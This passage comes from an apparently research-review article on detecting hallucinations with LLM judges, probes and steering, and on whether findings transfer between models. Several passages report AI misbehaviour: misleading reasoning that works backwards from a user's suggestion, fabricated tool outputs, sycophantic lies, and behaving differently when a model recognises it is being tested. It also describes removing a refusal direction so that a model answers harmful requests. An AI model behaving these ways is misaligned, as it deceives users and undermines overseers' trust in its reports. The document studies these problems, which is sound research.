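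The team's later tests gave lower figures. On MT-bench, again with GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna-13B scored 6.39 and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, so Vicuna's score was 80% of GPT-3.5's. None of these percentages measures truthfulness, because accuracy was only one of four criteria. Gudibande and colleagues' crowd workers also overrated models that had learned ChatGPT's style.

### Measured biases in judge models

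Zheng and colleagues followed the announcement with a study of GPT-4 as a judge. To test whether the order of answers matters, they had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each question and showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and in 30% it favoured whichever answer came first. GPT-3.5 as the judge was consistent in 46% of cases and an early version of Claude in 24%. The paired answers were often nearly indistinguishable, so judges are probably more consistent on ordinary pairs.

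Another test padded 23 answers that contained a list with a reworded copy of that list. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 9% of cases, and the other two judges preferred it in 91%.

GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 cases, including for some questions it could solve when asked separately. This fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand.

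In the same study, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (81%). These figures leave out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. When those are included as ties, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. GPT-4 therefore predicted an expert's preference about as well as another expert did. But the experts chose the answer they preferred, which was not necessarily the more truthful one.

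These judges date from 2023. Newer ones are more capable but can still disagree about whether a method helps, as they did in Sun's test of self-critique.

A judge trained specifically to assess truthfulness also makes errors. The GPT-3 judge trained by Lin and colleagues agreed with human labels on 90–96% of the answers from models left out of its training. If a judge mislabels 10% of true answers and 10% of false ones, a real increase in true answers from 50% to 60% will appear as an increase from 50% to 58%. The distortion can be much larger if the judge's errors depend on style. For example, if it accepts false answers that sound cautious, a method that only makes a model sound cautious will appear to make it more truthful.

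### Template, temperature and compression

The same model can get different scores on the same questions if researchers run it differently. With the wrong chat template, for example, a model may not stop where it should. In *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, the scoring software read everything the open-weight models wrote, including text after the first end marker, so an answer could count as correct because of that extra text.

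The rest of the prompt also affects detection scores. In *The Illusion of Progress*, adding five example questions and answers raised one probability-based detector's average AUROC on Llama from 0.62 to 0.76.

Sampling temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a myth a probability of 0.6 and the true answer 0.4. At T = 1 it gives the true answer 40% of the time, and at T = 0.5 about 31% of the time. At T = 0 (greedy decoding), it always outputs the myth. Lowering the temperature would help if the true answer had the higher probability. Over a whole benchmark, these effects can partly cancel out. In Sun's study, low-temperature sampling changed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by only 1 point.

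Researchers often compress a model to fit on a smaller graphics card. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces a model with seven billion parameters from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, but it also rounds the weights, which slightly changes the hidden states and token probabilities. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one greedy decoding picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. A probe fitted to the full model may also need refitting for the compressed one.

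### What to check in a study

- **Definition:** The paper should state whether "hallucination" means false or merely unsupported, and how it counts refusals and requests for clarification.
- **Human check:** People should have labelled a random sample of the study's own answers, using the same definition as the automatic labels.
- **Simple baselines:** A probe should beat a classifier that uses only the answer's length and wording.
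- **Separate data:** Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA for models that haven't seen any of its questions. If researchers used some of them to fit a probe, find a steering direction or choose settings, a test on other data is needed as well.
- **Other kinds of falsehood:** A claim about hallucination in general needs tests on obscure facts and long answers as well as myths.
- **Judge:** The judge should have a reference answer where one exists and see pairs in both orders. A second judge should give the same overall result.
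- **Informativeness:** The paper should report how many answers became evasive, not just how many became true.
- **Settings:** Both sides of a comparison should use the same model version, template, temperature and compression.
- **Sample size:** For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points with all 817 TruthfulQA questions and 10 points with 100.

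## Do findings carry over from one model to another?

Some findings carry over well. A truth direction from a base model works almost unchanged in the chat model made from it, and a probe on one open-weight model can detect errors in text from another model, even a closed one. It is much less clear whether closed models produce falsehoods the same way open ones do, because outsiders can't read their hidden states. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, whose researchers found a mechanism in one of its Claude models that resembles one in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google.

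### From a base model to its chat version

Chat training starts from the base model's weights, so the two models' hidden states have the same size and probably much the same layout. This lets researchers take a direction found in one model and apply it directly to the other. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

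They used simple true and false statements on six topics. For each topic, they computed a difference-of-means direction from the other five, once in the base model and once in the chat model. They used both directions to classify statements using the chat model's hidden states, and to steer the chat model into giving the opposite verdict on a statement. A steering effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model put all its probability on the opposite verdict. The table gives the results for Llama.

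| Topic | Accuracy, chat model's direction | Accuracy, base model's direction | Steering effect, chat model's direction | Steering effect, base model's direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
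| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction did about as well as the chat model's own, averaging 93.2% accuracy against 92.7%. Du and colleagues report the same pattern for Mistral. For simple facts, a researcher could therefore develop a probe on a base model and use it on the chat version.

The result may not extend to harder cases. The statements were uncontroversial, and the prompt asked the model to label each one "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the test didn't show whether steering would change an ordinary answer. Ying and colleagues' probes were also worse at detecting sycophantic lies in chat models than in base models, which suggests that chat training changes how models represent at least some kinds of falsehood.

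When Du and colleagues copied hidden states from the base model into the chat model, the chat model almost always used the facts encoded in them, but copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that chat training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones. If so, a study of the base model alone would miss part of what the chat model does.

Refusal of harmful requests transferred much worse. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. They removed it from the chat model's hidden states to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and added it to make the model refuse harmless ones. The table shows the share of 100 requests that the chat version of Llama refused.

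| Requests | No change | Chat model's direction | Base model's direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, direction removed | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Harmless, direction added | 0% | 100% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the finished chat model. But adding it to an intermediate version with only supervised fine-tuning raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%, so the later training stages may account for much of the change. This would fit the idea that a model learns which statements are true during pretraining and what to refuse during chat training.

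### Known and unknown names

A chat model can also decline to answer because it lacks the information. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found that this kind of refusal depends partly on a representation the base model already has of whether it recognises a name.

They found it with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each hidden state x as a sum of vectors from a large fixed dictionary:

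x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Each d is a vector in the dictionary, each a is its strength, and b is a constant vector. Training rewards an accurate sum with as few non-zero strengths as possible. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature, and many features are active only on text about one recognisable thing. Adding a multiple of d to the hidden state is a form of steering.

Ferrando and colleagues asked base versions of Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They scored each feature on each type of name by taking the share of unknown names on which it was active and subtracting the share of known names. For example, a feature active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones scores 0.85 for players. A feature's overall score is the lowest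 of its four scores, which favours features that work for every type of name. If the example feature scores 0.70 for films, 0.65 for songs and 0.40 for cities, its overall score is 0.40.

The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues then added these features to the hidden states of the chat version while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature made it refuse almost every time. Preventing the model from writing to that feature's direction greatly reduced refusals, and adding the known-name feature reduced them slightly. In one example, the chat model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown but made up an answer when the known-name feature was added.

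This is compatible with what Du and colleagues found about harmful requests. Recognising names is useful in a base model even if it never refuses, because later attention heads retrieve facts about names the model has learned. Adding the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model had learned it. Chat training seems to have connected this existing signal to refusal.

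The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was also very strong, as the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state. It changed the model's behaviour more than its answers about itself. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names, and steering shifted this only a little.

### From one open-weight model to another

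Researchers can't apply a direction from Llama to Gemma in this way. The two models' hidden states can differ in length, and even when the lengths match, the same position may not represent the same thing in both. Researchers can instead give Gemma's answer to Llama as text and apply a Llama probe to Llama's hidden states.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested this with the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B. The models wrote long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, a closed model with web search, then marked which of these details it could support. Probes scored every token, and each detail's score was the highest among its tokens.

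The probes worked well on the models' own answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A probe trained together with LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons to the model's layers, reached 0.90.

Obeso and colleagues then trained a probe with adapters for each of the five models and tested it on the other four models' answers. Scores were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. A probe on Mistral Small 24B trained on labelled answers from Llama 3.1 8B also scored within 0.02 of one trained on Mistral's own, so a laboratory with a new model may not need to label thousands of that model's answers.

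Larger models made better detectors, and smaller models' errors were easier to detect. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small detector lacks the knowledge to recognise some of the correct facts in a larger model's output. For example, if a 70B model gives the right birth year for a minor official, an 8B detector may be unable to distinguish it from an invented one. A 70B detector would more often have learned such facts, and an 8B model's text would less often include facts that the detector hasn't learned. But larger models also had larger adapters, which may explain part of their advantage as detectors.

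This transfer is weak evidence that the five models hallucinate in the same way. All the probes could be detecting that a detail is obscure, which is a property of the text. The labels make this more likely, because Obeso and colleagues counted a detail as hallucinated if Claude found too little information to decide. In their check with planted errors, the labelling caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. If 20 of 100 details were false, it would flag about 16 of them along with 13 true ones. A probe that had learned which true details Claude tends to flag would also transfer well, since Claude labelled every model's answers.

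Ashuach and colleagues' comparison, in which a model's own hidden states had only a tiny advantage over another model's, points the same way.

### Reading a closed model's text

The same arrangement works for a closed model, because the detector needs only the text that the model wrote. Two studies from 2026 used it on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that six models wrote from source material in the prompt. Two of the six models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are closed.

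In *Grounding Probes*, an open-weight observer model processes the source, the question and the finished answer without generating text. The method averages the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens, and a linear probe uses this average to estimate the chance that the answer contains something the source doesn't support. The table gives the results with Qwen2.5 14B as the observer.

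| Model that wrote the answers | Answers with hallucinations | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.2% | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.92 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.89 |
| Average of the six | | 0.86 |
| All answers together | | 0.89 |

The score for all answers together is higher than the average because some models hallucinate much more often than others. I estimate from the table's rates that a detector that only recognised which model wrote each answer would reach an AUROC of about 0.72 on the combined set and 0.5 on any single model's answers. The separate scores are therefore a better guide to how well a detector recognises hallucinations. The GPT-4 score is imprecise because only 42 of its 450 answers contained hallucinations.

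The probe was trained on other answers by all six models. To test it on an unfamiliar model, the study excluded one model's answers at a time from the training data, along with the test prompts. The AUROC fell by an average of 0.003, and the study estimates that testing on an unfamiliar model probably lowers it by no more than about 0.02. This is good evidence that the probe transfers between models, at least among 2023 models on this benchmark.

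*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) took a similar approach with seven reader models from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. It combined 18 kinds of measurement. The most important was how much each attention head attends to the source. Each reader's best AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.81 and 0.84.

Singh, Paudel and Roy's separate result for GPT-4, an AUROC of 0.85, isn't evidence about GPT-4, because the processed data didn't record which model wrote each answer and they divided the test answers into six artificial groups of 377 instead. Their finding that a 3B Llama reader beat an 8B one is also weak, because the gap was at most 0.005. On a benchmark left out of training, the seven readers had a balanced accuracy of 67% to 70%, below the 75% of MiniCheck, an existing fact-checking model that doesn't need access to hidden states.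 They attribute this to longer source documents, which averaged about 3,000 characters, while those in training were cut off at 1,200.

The size of the reader mattered little in both studies. In *Grounding Probes*, going from 3 to 14 billion parameters raised the AUROC by only 0.015. Obeso and colleagues found a clearer benefit from size, probably because their detectors had no source document to work from. A small model can compare an answer with a document in its prompt, but without one it can only check facts it has learned, such as a person's birth year.

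The observer's hidden states contain more information about whether an answer is supported than its own verdict does. When asked directly whether an answer contained anything unsupported, the four observers scored between 0.42 and 0.73, while the probes scored 0.88 to 0.89. However, the probes were trained on 15,090 labelled answers, whereas the observers were tested with only one untuned prompt.

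None of this shows how GPT-4 came to write an unsupported sentence. The test doesn't use GPT-4's hidden states, and the observer's hidden states depend only on the text. Suppose three closed models all state that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. One learned the myth, one guessed, and one represents the claim as false but makes it to please the user. If the context and wording are the same, the observer gives all three the same score, so a text-based detector can flag the claim as wrong but can't tell whether the model was lying or mistaken.

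### Inside Claude

Studying how a closed model produces a falsehood requires access to its weights. Anthropic's researchers did such a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They broke its computation into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and traced which features strengthened or suppressed others on particular prompts.

Claude didn't recognise the name Michael Batkin. When prompted for his sport without the chat format, it continued the sentence with "Pickleball", but in a chat it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of this person.

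The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any chat. An unfamiliar name, such as Batkin, strengthens them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress them, and Claude replies "Basketball". Artificially strengthening the known-answer features for Batkin made Claude name a seemingly random sport. Weakening those features for Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

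This mechanism could also explain some real hallucinations. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. The features for known names and answers were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. Claude may have learned Karpathy's name but none of his papers, and recognising the name may have weakened its tendency to decline.

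This closely resembles what happens in Gemma. In both models, a representation of familiarity with a name influences whether the model answers, and strengthening it leads to invented facts. The signal is also connected to refusal in chat in both, although base models readily guess.

The results also differed between the models. Adding the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline a question about a well-known basketball player, but activating the unknown-name features in Claude wasn't enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. The interventions on Claude also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, which the researchers took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

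The Claude study is only partly independent, because its researchers knew of Ferrando and colleagues' work and set out to look for mechanisms that prevent hallucination. It also rests on a few worked examples, while the Gemma study used a large set of names. But the Claude researchers could have found no such features, or found that changing them did nothing. I consider the study the best evidence so far that a finding about hallucination in a small open-weight model can hold in a closed one.

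Outsiders can't repeat the experiment and have to rely on what the owner publishes. Anthropic has continued this kind of work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoder features, to investigate the model's behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes hidden states in words. Any such method needs the control that Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ran on earlier ones, to check that the descriptions come from the hidden states and not from information already stored in the describing model.

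### Does the mechanism survive in larger models?

The evidence that findings carry over to larger models is mixed. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found the same name-recognition signal in Qwen3.6-27B, a model with reasoning training and more than ten times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B. The best single feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81, and the signal was again strongest in the middle layers. A linear probe reached 0.89, though the difference could be due to chance. But steering with the single feature had no effect on whether the model declined appropriately.

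Vicentino then switched off 200 features at once, which had a much larger effect than switching off 200 random ones. But the intervention made the model invent more. When a Claude model checked the answers about known names, the share of wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of right ones had fallen from 8% to zero. A researcher who only counted refusals could have mistaken this result for success.

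The starting figures are odd, because a model should answer more than 8% of questions about known names correctly. Either the questions were hard or the grading was strict, so either way the experiment is weak evidence of how the model handles facts it can reliably recall.

Steering had a strong effect in Gemma 2 2B and a weaker one in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while steering a single feature had no effect in Qwen3.6-27B. The effect may weaken with size, perhaps because larger models spread the signal over more features, but the differences could also come from the models' families and training, or from the different sources of their feature dictionaries. Results from Claude 3.5 Haiku don't settle the question either, because Anthropic's researchers changed groups of features in that model.

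Some other findings don't get weaker with size. Marks and Tegmark found a more general truth direction in the 70B Llama 2 model than in the 13B one. Cooney's lie detectors also worked better on more capable models, at least when a prompt had told those models to lie. But Gekhman and colleagues found much less hidden knowledge in Qwen3 32B than in Gemma 2 9B. A finding can be stronger, weaker or different in a larger model, and I don't see a way to predict which without testing.

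### Long reasoning, tools and awareness of tests

Most of the experiments on small models used short answers written without long reasoning. If a model reasons for thousands of tokens first, the hidden state at the end of the question may be a poor predictor of the final answer, because most of the reasoning is still to come. The model may also state something false and correct it later. A probe applied to every token would flag the false step, and its user would have to decide whether that counts as a hallucination.

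Obeso and colleagues trained probes only on names, dates and similar details, then applied them to step-by-step solutions to maths problems. With Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe still reached an encouraging AUROC of 0.86. However, these solutions were much shorter than the reasoning of current models, and the model had no special training for long reasoning.

Visible reasoning can also misrepresent what a model computes. In one example, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation it couldn't do and suggested an answer. Claude wrote steps that led to this answer, but its features showed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion. Reading hidden states can reveal this, but probes developed on short trivia answers may not.

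A model with a search tool can look up Michael Batkin rather than rely on memory, so its typical hallucination may instead be to misreport the page it found. The detectors that compare an answer with a source are closer to this situation than those that test memory. The name-recognition mechanism could still matter, for example if a familiar name made a model less likely to search, but none of the studies above tested that.

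Models can also invent a tool's output. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with 500 prompts that required tools the model didn't have, such as running code or reading files. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided hallucinating on only 26.0% of them, and Mythos Preview on 84.8%. Earlier models often wrote out a fake command and result, while Mythos Preview pointed out that the tool was missing. Hallucination rates can evidently differ this much between two closed models from the same company, so a rate measured on Llama 3.1 8B is a poor guide to either of them.

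If a model recognises that it is being tested and answers more carefully as a result, its score will overstate its truthfulness in ordinary use. This awareness could also mislead a probe. If all the dishonest examples come from contrived role-plays and all the honest ones from everyday questions, the probe could learn to detect contrived situations instead of dishonesty. More capable models probably represent that distinction more clearly.

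Access to hidden states is a partial remedy. Anthropic inhibited Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of evaluation awareness and tested the model in that state for deception and sycophancy, among other things. Researchers outside Anthropic could do the same with an open-weight model, but not with Claude.

### Are small models good test systems?

Small models are clearly good enough for some purposes, such as finding flaws in a benchmark or a method. If six surface features separate HaluEval's true answers from its false ones, the flaw is in the dataset and weakens results on models of any size. Similarly, CCS can satisfy its loss by detecting negation, and a larger model doesn't remove that possibility.

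Small models are also a reasonable place to look for mechanisms, because experiments on them take little enough compute to repeat with different names, prompts and random controls, and other people can check the results. Ferrando and colleagues needed thousands of forward passes and a public dictionary of features for every layer, which they had for Gemma 2. Their work gave Anthropic's researchers specific findings to test in Claude, and much of it held up, though a negative result would also have been useful.

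Findings are least likely to carry over when they depend on how much a model has learned. A 2B model gets many questions wrong because it never learned the answers. A much larger model has learned more of those facts, so a greater share of its errors may come from misleading prompts, long reasoning or a tendency to please the user. Simhi and colleagues found little overlap between the questions that different models got wrong despite having learned the answers, even among models of similar size. A detector that works mainly by detecting missing knowledge could therefore do well on the small model but miss many of the large one's errors.

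Published cases may also overstate how often findings carry over. The name-recognition mechanism is well known partly because it carried over, and researchers may be less likely to publish when they look for a mechanism in a large model and don't find it. We can't estimate from one success in Claude what share of findings from small models would transfer.

Testing several sizes within one family would help, since a result that appears only in the smallest model is weak support for a general claim. The sizes should extend well beyond the 3 to 14 billion parameters of most current studies. Obeso and colleagues showed that probing a 70B model is practical, and much larger open-weight models are available to anyone with enough hardware. A result that held from 2B to 70B and in a trillion-parameter model would not prove anything about a closed model, but differences in scale would be a much weaker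 reason to doubt that it applies there.
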